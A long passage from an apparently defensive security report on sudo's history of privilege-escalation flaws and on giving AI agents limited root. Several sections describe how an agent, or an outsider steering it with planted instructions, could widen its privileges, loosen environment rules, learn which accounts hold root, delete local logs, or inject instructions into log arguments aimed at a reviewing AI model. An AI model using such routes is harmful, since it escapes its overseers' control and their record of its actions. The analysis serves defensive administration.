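Sudo's developers fixed this in November 2009 but did not at first list it as a security alert. In May 2010 a user, highc (2010), wrote in *Rating a Security alert* that the bug was causing potential breaches and that it was hard to get the right attention for it. The user's employer treated every unlisted bug as merely functional. The list on Sudo's website now includes the bug, along with CVE-2009-0034, a group-matching error in versions 1.6.9 to 1.6.9p19 that let certain users run a command under a different account from the one in their rule.

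A sudo rule can let a user run a command as anyone except root, by allowing `ALL` accounts and then excluding root. In versions before 1.8.28, such a user could run the command as root anyway, because sudo mishandled a special user ID (Miller, 2019, *Sudo*). Joe Vennix of Apple found the flaw, CVE-2019-14287. Sudo also logged these commands under a meaningless user number instead of root, so someone searching the log for commands run as root would have missed them.

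The bug's severity depended on the rule. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-14287* says that only specific, non-default configurations were vulnerable, and that the user could run only the command in the rule. That limit helps if the command prints a user's ID, as in one of Miller's examples, but not if it is the editor vi, as in another, because vi is root-equivalent when it runs as root. Rules that listed the permitted accounts instead of using `ALL` were not affected.

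The most recent of these flaws, CVE-2025-32462, concerned the part of a rule that names the machine. Sudo's host option lets users list their permissions on another computer. According to *CVE-2025-32462* (Miller, 2025), sudo versions 1.8.8 to 1.9.17 also accepted the option when running a command or editing a file. Someone with permission to run a command on one machine could then run it on another where the policy did not allow it. Rich Mirch of the security firm Stratascale discovered the flaw. *PT-2025-27465* (Mirch, 2025) gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and notes that it had existed for more than 12 years. According to FreeBSD, release 1.9.17p1 fixed both this flaw and CVE-2025-32463, which let even users without any sudo rule become root.

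Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32462* notes that the host flaw was most dangerous where many computers shared one policy file, an arrangement the machine field exists to support. A computer whose policy contained only its own rules was not exposed. One rule in the manual lets the user jen run any command on every machine except four servers. The flaw would have let her bypass that exception.

The same could happen with an agent that has full root on a test machine and none on the production servers, if all of them use one policy. Giving each machine only the rules that apply to it would have avoided this, but would have meant maintaining several files. Simple rules were also safer from the 2009 negation bug and the 2019 flaw, because both required an exclusion. They did not protect against the 2005 flaw, which required only an ordinary rule for one harmless command with an `ALL` rule after it.

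## Environment variables and other inherited settings

Even when a rule is precise and sudo applies it correctly, the permitted program may do something the administrator did not expect. A program's behavior depends on both its arguments and the settings it inherits from whoever started it.

### How a harmless script can give away root

Suppose an administrator writes a script that reports how full the disks are. Only root can change the script, and a sudo rule lets one user run it as root with no arguments. The script has no shell escape and the rule has no wildcard. But the script probably calls other programs by name alone, so the shell searches for them in the directories listed in the `PATH` environment variable. If the user controls that list, they can substitute another program with the same name, and the script will run it as root.

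Other variables set where a program looks for shared libraries, which editor it starts or where it finds its configuration. They are useful under an ordinary account, where a developer can, for example, try a newer library without changing the copy everyone else uses.

On most systems, the dynamic linker, which loads shared libraries, discards the variables that control it when a set-user-ID program starts, before sudo's own code runs. It leaves the variables that control shells and programming languages. Some systems also disable risky features in set-user-ID programs, but according to sudo's manual, sudo by default sets both the real and effective user IDs of the command to root's. The command then looks like any other program that root started, so sudo has to deal with the caller's variables itself.

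### Bash, Bash again and Perl

Sudo originally passed on the caller's environment except for a denylist of variables that its developers knew to be dangerous. Between November 2004 and January 2006, people kept finding dangerous variables that were missing from the list.

The first gap involved Bash, the usual shell on Linux, which can read functions (named pieces of script) from environment variables when it starts. According to Sudo's advisory, a user with permission to run a Bash script as root could supply a function named after a program the script called, and Bash would run the function instead. On most Linux systems, the flaw also affected scripts written for the standard shell, `/bin/sh`, because Bash ran those too. Sudo 1.6.8p2 fixed it by removing variables that looked like Bash functions. A report that Jeppesen (2004) posted on the bug tracker of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, already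 suggested checking whether other shells had the same feature.

The second gap also involved Bash, which has a debugging mode that prints each line of a script as it runs. Environment variables can turn this mode on and change what it prints, and Bash may run commands while working out what to print. According to sudo's advisory, Tavis Ormandy discovered the flaw and version 1.6.8p10 fixed it. Miller (2005), in *Sudo version 1.6.8p11 now available, fixes security issue*, listed versions back to 1.3.1 as affected, so the flaw already existed when the developers fixed the first one.

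Version 1.6.8p12 fixed a flaw involving Perl, a scripting language. Perl has variables that name directories to search for library files before the system's own. A user with permission to run a Perl script as root could therefore make it load a different library, unless the script used Perl's "taint" mode, which ignores these variables. Ubuntu's *CVE-2005-4158* (2005) dates the flaw's publication to 11 December. Ubuntu's own fix, released on 6 January and described in *USN-235-1* (2006), also removed similar variables for Python, Ruby and the shell zsh. Three days later Ubuntu issued another update, *USN-235-2* (2006), because Ormandy had noticed one more Python variable.

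The list had the same weakness as a sudoers rule that allows every command except the dangerous ones. To complete it, sudo's developers would have needed to know every variable that affects every program an administrator might permit, including a site's own scripts.

All three of sudo's advisories also offered a more general remedy, an existing option called `env_reset` that clears all but a few environment variables but was off by default. Within a week of the first advisory, Josh Bressers replied to Novy (2004), *CVE-2004-1051 bash scripts run via Sudo can be subverted*, on Red Hat's bug tracker. He argued that the fix for Bash functions gave "a false sense of security" and that `env_reset` should be on by default. He also thought that the flaw should not worry sudo's users much, because sudo exists to give *trusted* people some of root's abilities. That is reasonable for a small team of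 colleagues, but not for an administrator who has chosen limited root because they do not fully trust the user.

These flaws mattered only where users had limited root. Ubuntu noted that they did not affect its default installation, or any setup that gives certain users full root, because those users had nothing to gain.

The denylist did have one late success in 2014, when researchers disclosed Shellshock, a serious flaw in how Bash reads functions from environment variables. In a sudo mailing list discussion that includes *security bug* (Bradshaw, 2014), one user pointed out that sudo had been removing such functions for ten years, and that Shellshock would otherwise have been a worse disaster. Blocking a known danger is worthwhile as an extra precaution.

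### How clearing the environment became the default

Debian adopted an allowlist before sudo did. Its first version let through only the terminal type and language settings, which was secure but "too strict for some environments" (Schulze, 2006, *New sudo packages fix privilege escalation*). In April 2006, Debian therefore allowed several more variables and turned `env_reset` on by default.

*sudo (1.6.8p12-5ubuntu1)* (Pitt, 2007) describes Ubuntu's different attempt to fix the problem "once and for all". Users with limited sudo rights kept only variables known to be safe, while users with full root kept all of theirs, so as not to "drive admins and developers up the wall". This was sensible because someone who can already run any command as root does not need a variable to do it.

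Sudo 1.6.9 made `env_reset` the default. Miller (2007), in *sudo 1.6.9 beta 1 is now available*, called this the biggest change in the release. The second release candidate came out on 6 July 2007, and McLaughlin (2007), in *cvs commit*, recorded that FreeBSD had adopted the final version by 21 July. The default therefore arrived in July 2007, two years and eight months after sudo's first advisory had suggested the option. According to Miller (2010), in *Regarding SUDO behaviour change with environment variable handling in RedHat 5*, some users had it sooner because Red Hat and many other vendors had already enabled it in the policy files they shipped.

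Four other options adjust the cleaning:

- `env_keep` lists further variables to keep from the caller's environment.
- `env_check` lists variables to keep only if their values look safe, which for most of them means containing no `%` or `/`. This protects badly written programs that would misinterpret those characters.
- `env_delete` lists variables to remove when `env_reset` is off. It is the old denylist.
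- `secure_path` replaces the caller's `PATH` with a list of directories that the administrator chooses. It is off by default.

The manual recommends leaving `env_reset` on because "it is not possible to block all potentially dangerous environment variables". However, `env_reset` does not always solve the problem in the disk script, since sudo can keep the caller's `PATH` while clearing most other variables. To protect a script that calls programs by short names, the administrator also has to set `secure_path` or write full paths in the script.

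A rule can also carry the `SETENV` tag, which lets the user set variables for the command without these restrictions. According to the manual, only trusted users should have this ability. A rule that permits `ALL` commands includes the tag automatically, which does no extra harm if the commands run as root.

### The trouble with HOME

The variable `HOME` contains the path of the user's home directory, where many programs look for configuration files and some languages look for libraries. If sudo keeps the caller's `HOME`, a program running as root may load configuration or code that the caller wrote. The sudo manual strongly discourages keeping it, because a user who is allowed to run only a few commands might then be able to run any command through sudo.

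Sudo kept `HOME` by default until version 1.7.4, so the 2007 change that cleared the environment had left this gap open. Miller (2019) explained in *how sudo handles $HOME* that sudo had once done little more than change the user ID. It now tries to create the environment the target user would get by logging in, which has proved safer because it matches what other programs assume.

A Fedora user reported the change as a bug on Red Hat's bug tracker and worked around it by adding `HOME` to `env_keep`. People like to keep their own editor settings and command shortcuts, which they lose when root's home directory replaces theirs.

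Ubuntu went further and patched sudo to keep `HOME` for everyone. According to Launchpad's *Ubuntu patch to add HOME to env_keep makes custom commands vulnerable*, this created a hole in an apparently safe rule for a single Python script, because the caller could replace any Python package by putting files in their own home directory. An administrator who had read sudo's manual would have expected `env_reset` to prevent this. The report suggested keeping `HOME` only for administrators who could already run any command as root. In 2019 an Ubuntu developer asked whether sudo would adopt Ubuntu's behaviour. Miller replied that this was "extremely unlikely" and supported removing the patch.

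### Three later flaws

Clearing the environment ended the series of bugs in which sudo failed to remove a dangerous variable. But sudo still had to clear the environment correctly, and it also reads a few variables itself.

CVE-2010-1646 was a flaw in `secure_path`. If the environment contained more than one `PATH` variable, sudo replaced only the first. According to Sudo's advisory, most programs use the first one, but some, including Bash, may use the last. A user with permission to run a Bash script could therefore bypass `secure_path` if the script did not set `PATH` itself. The flaw affected only sites that used `secure_path`, and versions 1.6.9p23 and 1.7.2p7 fixed it.

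CVE-2014-0106 affected only sites that had turned `env_reset` off. Sudo lets users specify variables on the command line and is supposed to check them against the policy. Sudo's *Security policy bypass when env_reset is disabled* explains that a logic error reversed this check, so sudo accepted the variables it should have refused. A user could then run any program with the privileges of a command they were permitted to run. The flaw was in versions 1.6.9 to 1.8.4p5, and the developers had already removed it from newer versions by rewriting the code. Ubuntu's security team gave it a low priority in *CVE-2014-0106* (2014), partly because "not using env_reset is insecure anyway".

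CVE-2023-22809 is more worrying for anyone planning to give an agent limited root, because it was in sudoedit, the feature that keeps the editor from running as root. Sudoedit has to read the caller's environment variables to choose an editor. According to Synacktiv (2023), the security firm that found the flaw, their contents became part of the command that sudo passed to its own editing code. As a result, a user allowed to edit one file could edit any file, usually as root. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-22809* rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

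The user needed permission to use sudoedit, but that permission could be for a file as harmless as the login message. The sudo project lists versions 1.8.0 to 1.9.12p1 as affected. Synacktiv reported the flaw on 23 December 2022, Miller sent a patch on 5 January, and they made the flaw public on 18 January. For administrators who could not update at once, Red Hat suggested configuring sudoedit to delete the three variables that choose an editor. Unlike the denylists of 2005, this list had a good chance of being complete, because sudo's code determined which variables mattered.

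### What root inherits from an agent

An agent inherits its environment from the software that launched it and can usually change it for the commands it runs. Developers' environments tend to contain many variables that select language versions, add library directories and configure tools. Sudo removes most of these by default. The danger is that when an agent's command fails as root because a variable is missing, someone will fix it by adding the variable to `env_keep` or turning `env_reset` off. An agent with permission to edit the sudo policy might do this itself, although that permission already gives it full root.

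Sudo also limits other things a command could inherit. It closes files the caller left open, except standard input, output and error. By default, it stops the command from writing a core dump, a copy of a crashed program's memory, because another program might later read that file as trusted input.

Sudo gives the working directory less protection. It normally starts a command in the caller's current directory, where many development tools look for a configuration file. For an agent, this is often a project directory full of files that it wrote or downloaded. Suppose an agent may run one deployment tool as root, with fixed arguments, and the tool reads its settings from the current directory. The agent controls those settings, and so does anyone who contributed a file to the project. Since version 1.9.3, an administrator can set `runcwd` to start the command in a fixed directory instead.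 This prevents the problem only if the agent cannot write to that directory and the tool does not load files from elsewhere that the agent can edit.

Any script, library or configuration file that a permitted command reads can influence it as much as an environment variable can, but sudo has no equivalent of `env_reset` for these files. Sudo cannot determine in advance which files a program will open, and programs often legitimately read files that their users wrote. In CVE-2025-32463, the flaw that let users without any sudo rule become root, sudo itself used a configuration file from a directory the caller controlled, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.

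A human operator who restarts services might change a configuration file once a month, but a coding agent creates and edits files all day, installs libraries in its home directory and adjusts start-up scripts to make its tools work. Any of those files could later affect a command that runs as root, even if nobody intends it. For example, an agent might install an experimental library to get one program working, and a maintenance script might load it as root the following week. An outsider who can get the agent to save a file could affect a root command in a similar way, without the agent running anything suspicious at the time.

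If the agent shares a developer's account, it can change the start-up files that the developer's shell reads from the home directory. Such a change may influence commands that the developer later runs with full sudo rights, even if the agent's own sudo rule is narrow.

### A new account for each task

One answer is to create a separate account for each task and delete it afterwards. The new account has an empty home directory, with no libraries or settings left over from earlier work, and ordinary file permissions keep it out of the developer's files. Anything harmful the agent saves there during a task is deleted with the account. This is much easier for software than for people, who want to keep their settings from one task to the next.

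Using a new account for each task is a good precaution, but within a single task the agent can still write a file and then run a root command that reads it. Most tasks are also supposed to leave something behind, such as changes to a project, which the next account inherits. The administrator also has to delete any other files the old account left on the machine, because Unix records a file's owner as a number, and a later account that receives the same number will own those files.

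A new account therefore limits how long an agent's files can cause trouble, but not the kind of trouble they can cause during that time. The administrator still has to prevent permitted commands from reading files the agent can change.

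## Security flaws in sudo's own code

A bug in sudo itself can give an agent root even if the administrator has written exact rules, cleared the environment and kept the agent's files away from every permitted command. Sudo is a set-user-ID program, so it runs as root from the moment anyone starts it. Before it decides whether the caller may do anything, it has to interpret the caller's options and arguments, look up the account, read the policy and often ask for a password. Much of the text it handles in these steps comes from the caller. If a mistake in that code lets the caller take over the process, the caller has root regardless of the policy.

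Almost every account on a normal system can start sudo, because sudo has to run even to refuse a request. An agent with no sudo rules can still exploit some of these flaws. Updating sudo fixes them, and a machine where nobody needs sudo is safer without it. The "no new privileges" flag, which stops sudo from becoming root, also protects against them.

### Who can use a flaw

Any local user, meaning anyone who has an account on the machine or controls a program running there, can exploit the worst flaws. The best known is Baron Samedit (CVE-2021-3156), a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. The overwritten memory may control what the program does next, so a caller who chooses the excess data can sometimes take over the program. According to the Sudo project's *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping*, Baron Samedit let users become root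 without a password, even if the sudoers file did not list them.

The flaw arose from a mismatch between two pieces of code. When sudo runs a command through a shell, one piece adds backslashes before special characters, and the other removes the backslashes before sudo consults the policy. The removal code could run past the end of text that had not been through the first step. Normally it never received such text, but sudoedit accepted an option that makes sense only for shells, and with that option sudo ran the removal code without first adding backslashes. Correcting either piece of code was enough to prevent the attack, though the project recommended installing the complete fix.

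*CVE-2021-3156* (2021), by Qualys, the security firm that found the flaw, traces it to a change made in July 2011. Qualys told Miller about it on 13 January 2021 and made it public on 26 January, nine and a half years after the change. Its researchers had obtained full root on Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora. An attacker could exploit the flaw even from the account "nobody", which Unix systems set aside for processes that should have hardly any power. Updating sudo was the only remedy, and confirming that a machine had the update was awkward because distributions often repair a program without changing its main version number. The repaired sudo in Ubuntu 20.04 was still called 1.8.31, the same as the vulnerable one.

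Just as many people could exploit the 2025 chroot flaw, CVE-2025-32463, but it involved no memory error. Sudo has an option to run a command that treats a chosen directory as the whole file system, and the policy was supposed to control who could use it. Miller (2025), in *CVE-2025-32463*, explained that version 1.9.14 began looking up commands inside the caller's chosen directory while sudo was still evaluating the policy, so sudo in effect acted on the request before the policy check was complete. A configuration file in that directory could then make sudo load the caller's own code as root. The University of Toronto's *Notification regarding two new vulnerabilities in SUDO* states that the default configuration was vulnerable, and Harel (2025), in *CVE‑2025‑32463*, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

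Version 1.9.17p1 reversed the change, and the developers plan to remove the feature. Miller called it error-prone and thought few people used it. The feature had already caused another flaw, CVE-2023-27320, in which sudo could free the same memory twice. The sudo project lists that flaw as affecting versions 1.9.8 to 1.9.13p1, so the two flaws affected nearly consecutive ranges of versions. Administrators who had never heard of the option still had its code on their machines, where any user could reach it.

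Other flaws depend on a setting. CVE-2019-18634 was a buffer overflow in sudo's `pwfeedback` option, which prints an asterisk for each key typed at the password prompt because the usual blank prompt confused people. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-18634* notes that a user without sudo privileges could exploit the flaw, but only if the option was on. The option is off by default in sudo, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-18634* (2020) notes that Linux Mint and elementary OS turn it on by default, which left their users exposed. *CVE-2019-18634* (2020) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists versions from 1.7.1 onwards as affected. Version 1.7.1 was out by December 2009, so the flaw went unnoticed for about ten years.

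Many other flaws can be exploited only by a user who already has permission to run at least one command through sudo. These include most of the errors in matching rules and cleaning the environment. The sudo project also lists two flaws from early 2010 that could allow a user with permission to run sudoedit to run any command. Giving an agent its first sudo rule, however harmless, therefore exposes the machine to these additional flaws.

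The main cases are:

| Flaw | Made public | Kind | Who could use it | How long it went unnoticed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt overflow | April 2002 | Memory error | Local users | From version 1.5.7 to 1.6.5p2 | Later versions |
| CVE-2019-18634 | January 2020 | Memory error | Any local user, if `pwfeedback` was on | About 10 years | A patched version, or turning the option off |
| Baron Samedit (CVE-2021-3156) | January 2021 | Memory error | Any local user | 9½ years | Versions 1.8.32 and 1.9.5p2 |
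| Chroot flaw (CVE-2025-32463) | June 2025 | Acting on a request before checking it | Any local user | About 2 years | Version 1.9.17p1 |
| Alert mail (CVE-2026-35535) | March 2026 | Failure to give up root | A local user who could also exploit another flaw | Disputed | Source code change in November 2025, distribution updates from March 2026 |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Radical Notion's *sudo project Vulnerabilities* counts two sudo flaws in it, Baron Samedit and the chroot flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2021-3156* (2021) also notes active exploitation of Baron Samedit, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* gives a similar warning about the chroot flaw. Both flaws worked from any account in the default configuration, which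 made them useful to an intruder who had broken into, say, a web server running under an account with few privileges. An AI agent that follows instructions planted by an outsider puts that outsider in much the same position.

A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody used it, because CISA started the catalogue only in 2021. The prompt overflow is much older. Users could put codes in sudo's password prompt that stood for their own name or the machine's, and sudo sometimes set aside too little memory for the result. According to the advisory on Sudo's website, exploiting such an error took detailed knowledge of how a system manages memory, but someone had already done it on Linux.

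### Two decades of trouble with alert mail

Sudo originally sent alerts to the administrator through a mail program that ran as the user who triggered the alert. That user could stop the program to avoid leaving a trace. According to the Sudo project's *Security Issue with Sudo and Postfix*, version 1.6.0 therefore began running the mail program as root.

This fix created a worse problem. The mail program still received most of the user's environment variables, and because both of its user IDs were root's, it had no indication that the variables were untrusted. Sebastian Krahmer of the Linux company SuSE found that a user might become root this way on machines with Postfix, a widely used mail program. Miller (2002) announced the flaw on 14 January in *Sudo Security Alert*. FreeBSD pointed out that the attacker needed no sudo rights, because an unauthorized attempt to use sudo triggered the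 mail.

Version 1.6.4 gave the mail program a clean environment. Version 1.6.5 added a build-time option to run the mail program as the calling user again. That option removes the danger of running the mail program as root, but it again lets the user stop the mail, which was the original weakness.

In January 2021, days after Baron Samedit became public, sudo was again found running its mail program as root. A report in the Openwall mailing list archive (2021) attributed this to sudo telling its mail code which user to run as before reading the caller's user ID. Miller quickly supplied a fix.

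The third episode was CVE-2026-35535. By then, sudo was supposed to give up root before starting the mail program. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-35535* explains that it did this through a series of requests to the kernel. If one of these failed, sudo carried on, and the mail program could start with privileges it should not have had. Oracle's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026) gives the flaw a preliminary severity score of 7.4 and rates an attack as highly complex, since those requests do not normally fail.

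In March 2026, Qualys showed how the sudo flaw could become useful to an attacker. It had found nine flaws in AppArmor's kernel code, which it named CrackArmor. Abbasi's *CrackArmor* describes the central one as a confused deputy, because a user without the right to change AppArmor's restrictions could get a trusted program to change them. Qualys combined this AppArmor flaw with sudo's alert mail and Postfix to obtain a root shell. The AppArmor code had been vulnerable since 2017, and Qualys estimated that more than 12.6 million business systems had AppArmor on by default. Qualys did not release its attack code.

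The 2002 and 2026 flaws were different bugs, and exploiting the 2026 one depended on something outside sudo. But in both cases, a feature for warning administrators about suspicious users gave those users a way to gain root. Sending a warning can mean starting a large, separate program when sudo has least reason to trust the caller, while writing a line to the system log needs much less code.

AppArmor, which played a part in this, was one of the measures that Seth Arnold of Ubuntu had recommended in place of noexec. Abbasi stresses, fairly, that the fault was in the implementation and that the idea of confining programs is sound. Confining an agent with AppArmor is still worthwhile, but AppArmor is also privileged code that an attacker can try to misuse, so an administrator should not assume that it and sudo will fail independently.

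Miller repaired the flaw in a source code change dated 8 November 2025, which Debian (2026) includes and which credits an AI tool, the ZeroPath AI Security Engineer, with the finding. The change's title describes a related fault, that sudo set the mail program's user but not its group, and the failed requests are mentioned only as an addition. That may be why distributions did not hurry. Ubuntu released its repair with the notice *USN-8092-1* (2026) on 12 March, so its users remained exposed for four months after the fix became public. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026) records no known exploitation as of April.

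The flaw's age is uncertain. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* lists the sudo packages in Ubuntu 20.04 and earlier as unaffected, but GCVE shows that Red Hat also patched much older versions, back to 1.8.6p3.

### Counting the advisories

From February 2001 to June 2025, the project published 33 security advisories, counting those on sudo's website and one early entry in the Sudo project's *Sudo Security Alerts*. By main cause, they divide roughly as follows:

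- **Rule matching:** 7, in which sudo applied a rule to the wrong user, account, machine or command.
- **Inherited settings:** 7, including the Postfix flaw.
- **Memory errors:** 6.
- **Sudoedit:** 5.
- **Passwords:** 4, in which sudo failed to ask for one when it should have.
- **Noexec:** 2.
- **Other:** 2, the chroot flaw and a 2017 flaw in which sudo misread information about the user's terminal.

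Some flaws could go in more than one group, such as the 2023 sudoedit flaw, which came through environment variables. However they are sorted, memory errors make up less than a fifth of the total, although they include some of the most severe flaws. Most of the rest are logic errors, in which sudo did what its code specified, but the code was wrong.

The total varies by source. The list in sudo-rs' *Past sudo CVEs* has 49 entries because it includes flaws for which sudo issued no separate advisory. That number excludes four disputed entries. Radical Notion counts 24 since 2003. None of these figures is weighted by severity, so a flaw that lets a user skip a password prompt counts as much as Baron Samedit.

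A larger problem is that people find flaws only where they look. Sudo's list has no advisories between April 2002 and September 2004, and then five in under fourteen months. The race condition among those five, for example, went back to version 1.3.1, so the increase does not mean that sudo had suddenly become worse. A count made in 2015 would have missed both Baron Samedit and CVE-2019-18634, although both had been in the code for years. A program with few recorded flaws may be well written or may have had few people examining it.

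For most of its history, sudo has depended heavily on one maintainer, Miller. Linuxiac's *Sudo’s Longtime Maintainer Appeals for Sponsorship to Sustain the Project* reports that after more than 30 years, he was looking for someone to fund the work. Outside auditors such as Qualys have helped, and AI tools now search this kind of code too and have found flaws in both sudo and the kernel. These searches may well increase the number of advisories, which would be an improvement if the fixes reach users quickly. Until they do, attackers can use each new advisory to locate the flaw.

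### Sudo-rs, doas and run0

Sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in Rust, began as an attempt to eliminate memory errors. Rust checks most uses of memory automatically, whereas sudo's language, C, leaves them to the programmer. Prossimo, a project that funds safer versions of important software, paid for the work from December 2022, and the first stable version was out by August 2023. Prossimo's *sudo and su* presents the rewrite as a way to make sure there are no more memory flaws, but sudo-rs' own list says that Rust should "mostly" prevent them. Some caution is sensible because sudo-rs still relies on the system's authentication modules, which are usually written in C.

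Sudo-rs avoids more of sudo's old flaws by leaving out features than by using Rust. In sudo-rs' list, four entries are avoided at least partly because of Rust. Another fifteen do not apply because sudo-rs lacks the feature involved or does not let administrators turn a protection off. Of the five flaws in the table above, Rust prevents the three memory errors. The other two are absent because sudo-rs has no option to change the root directory and sends no mail. The lack of mail, which Ubuntu describes as a deliberate design decision, protected sudo-rs users from the 2026 flaw.

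Because sudo-rs supports neither regular expressions nor file digests, an administrator has fewer ways to narrow a rule that grants limited root.

Sudo-rs has also had security flaws. According to sudo-rs, version 0.2.6 fixed two in the command that lists a user's rights, CVE-2025-46717 and CVE-2025-46718. CVELogic's *trifectatech sudo CVE Vulnerabilities* records that the second let a user with permission to run a single command see what other users were allowed to do. An agent could use this to learn which accounts have full root. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Sudo-Rs package* includes another flaw from 2025, in which sudo-rs, under certain settings, recorded the wrong user after a successful password check and might later skip a required check. A 2023 flaw could corrupt files when a user name contained unusual characters. These were logic errors, which Rust does not prevent.

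The developers of sudo-rs argue that decades of use have tested only the most common ways of using sudo, which weakens the case for keeping it. Past flaws support them, since those involving the chroot option, `pwfeedback` and an unexpected option for sudoedit all arose in less common uses. The developers also studied sudo's past flaws, and Ubuntu notes that they are working with Miller. However, sudo-rs is new and has had much less general use. It is probably the better choice on a machine that does not need the sudo features it lacks, mainly because it makes memory errors much less likely, and any user can reach such an error in sudo.

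Doas, from the operating system OpenBSD, leaves out even more features. It is a small program with a short configuration language. A rule can name a user, a target account and a command, and can either accept any arguments or require an exact match. Doas doesn't support wildcards in arguments, which administrators could misjudge, and it has no sudoedit, alert mail or plug-in system that could contain flaws. Sudo-rs' developers cite it as a lesson that code which seldom runs may not be worth including. Doas is still a set-user-ID program written in C, so a memory error in it could be as serious as one in sudo, but its small size makes such an error less likely and easier to find.

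Run0 can run a command as root without a set-user-ID program. It is part of systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. Run0 has only the caller's privileges, so it sends a request to systemd, which is already running as root. Once polkit, a separate authorization service, approves the request, systemd starts the command in a new session. The command is not a descendant of the caller's process, so it does not automatically inherit the caller's environment variables, open files or other settings. This design prevents most of the leaks that sudo has to clean up, and a memory error in run0 would give an attacker no additional privileges.

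A run0 request still reaches programs that run as root, so a flaw in systemd or polkit could have the same consequences as one in sudo. Run0 also has no equivalent of a sudoers rule that allows one exact command, so it is better suited to replacing full sudo access than to giving an agent limited root. Installing run0 leaves the machine's other set-user-ID programs in place, including su, which CrackArmor relied on and Ubuntu then hardened as well. An administrator who chooses run0 to avoid this kind of flaw has to find the remaining set-user-ID programs and decide which ones the agent's account needs to start.

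## Passwords, approval and logs

Three further safeguards can limit the damage from undiscovered flaws in sudo and from rules that are broader than an administrator realizes. Authentication checks that the right person is making a request, approval makes someone consider a command before it runs, and a log lets someone find out later what ran. All three happen within seconds when a person types a password into sudo, but an administrator has to arrange each one separately for an agent.

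### What a password proves

When sudo asks for a password, a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the account's owner is at the keyboard, rather than a passer-by or a background program. Typing it also gives the owner a moment to reconsider.

Sudo records each successful authentication and doesn't require another password for a few minutes. According to Debian's manual, an administrator can set `timestamp_timeout` to 0 to require a password every time, or to a negative number to keep the record valid until the machine restarts.

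This caching is reasonable for people, because someone who typed a password two minutes ago is probably still there. But if an agent runs commands under the developer's account in the same terminal session, sudo cannot distinguish its requests from the developer's. The password the developer typed for one command may then authorize another the developer never saw. Giving the agent a separate account prevents this, because sudo keeps separate records for each user.

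The `NOPASSWD` tag removes the password requirement. The manual's example is:

`ray rushmore = NOPASSWD: /bin/kill, /bin/ls, /usr/bin/lprm`

Ray can run all three programs as root on the machine rushmore without a password. The `NOPASSWD` tag applies to every command after it in the rule, unless a `PASSWD` tag reverses it. By default, a single `NOPASSWD` entry also lets the user list their sudo permissions without a password. This helps an agent look up what it may do instead of guessing, but an outsider steering the agent can get the same list.

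An unattended agent has nobody to type a password for it, so the administrator must either give the agent the password or use `NOPASSWD`. If the agent holds the password, entering it does not show that a person is present or wants this particular command. The password also has to be stored somewhere, perhaps in a file the agent can read or in the model's input, and it works for every sudo rule the account has.

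Setting `NOPASSWD` on one fixed command is usually safer than giving the agent a password, although it looks more careless. Any other rules for the account still require a password that the agent doesn't have. The risk is that administrators will exempt more commands over time, because when a password prompt stops the agent overnight, the easiest fix is to add another command to the `NOPASSWD` list, or to add `ALL` so that it doesn't happen again.

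### What sudo records

When sudo requires no password, the administrator relies more on the log. For each command it accepts, sudo records the time, the account, the terminal, the working directory, the target user and the command with its arguments. It does not record why the caller wanted the command, and it records whether the command succeeded only if the `log_exit_status` option is on.

When sudo refuses a request, it also records the reason. The reason may be that the user isn't listed in the policy, isn't allowed to use sudo on that machine, or isn't allowed to run that command. It may also be that the user typed three wrong passwords or tried to set a forbidden environment variable.

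Sudo logs all of these refusals by default, but it sends mail about far fewer of them. It sends an alert when a user is missing from the policy, but not when a listed user requests a forbidden command, unless the administrator has turned on `mail_no_perms`. Giving an agent its first sudo rule therefore stops the default alerts about any other command it tries to run through sudo.

The ordinary log also misses anything that an agent runs through a shell escape. Two kinds of optional logging go further:

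- **Sub-command logging.** The `log_subcmds` option records the other programs that a command starts, with much the same gaps and side effects as intercept.
- **Input and output recording.** The `log_input` and `log_output` options save what the user types and what the command prints, and an administrator can replay the session later. This can reveal commands built into a shell, which sub-command logging misses, but a program that quietly changes a file may print nothing.

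Recording has practical drawbacks. Input recordings can contain unencrypted passwords, so the manual suggests that recording output alone is enough in most cases. Recordings of archiving and copying tools can fill the disk. Sudo buffers recordings, so they may be incomplete until the command ends and are unsuitable for watching an agent live unless the administrator turns buffering off. Recording standard input can also change what a script does. If a shell is reading a script from standard input, a sudo command in the script can consume the remaining lines, so the shell never runs them.

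An agent that gains root can alter or delete any log on the same machine. Since version 1.9, sudo has been able to send its logs to a remote server. It then writes ordinary entries in both places but stores recordings of input and output only on the server. An agent without access to that server cannot change entries that have already arrived.

A remote log is likely to preserve the request through which an agent gained root, but little of what the agent did afterwards, because a process running as root doesn't need sudo. The log may lack even that request if the agent exploited a memory error such as Baron Samedit before sudo wrote an entry.

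The administrator also has to decide what happens when logging fails. When recording is on, sudo by default refuses to run a command if it cannot reach a log server, and it stops a running command if the connection breaks. This protects the record, but it could block an agent whose job is to repair the network. With a local log file, sudo by default runs the command even if it cannot write the entry.

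Sudo's log entries have not always been trustworthy. OSV's *CVE-2023-28486* (2023) records that sudo did not escape control characters in log messages before version 1.9.13, and lists affected versions back to 1.3.0. Control characters can make a terminal move the cursor or erase text, so an administrator who displayed the log might have seen something different from what the user ran. Sudo now writes these characters as visible codes, such as `#011` for a tab. CVE-2019-14287, the flaw in rules that exclude root, also produced false log entries.

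Escaping control characters in a log does not prevent prompt injection, which can be written in ordinary words. If a second AI model reviews the log, it reads command arguments that the first agent chose, possibly under an outsider's influence, and those arguments could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

### Asking a person to approve each command

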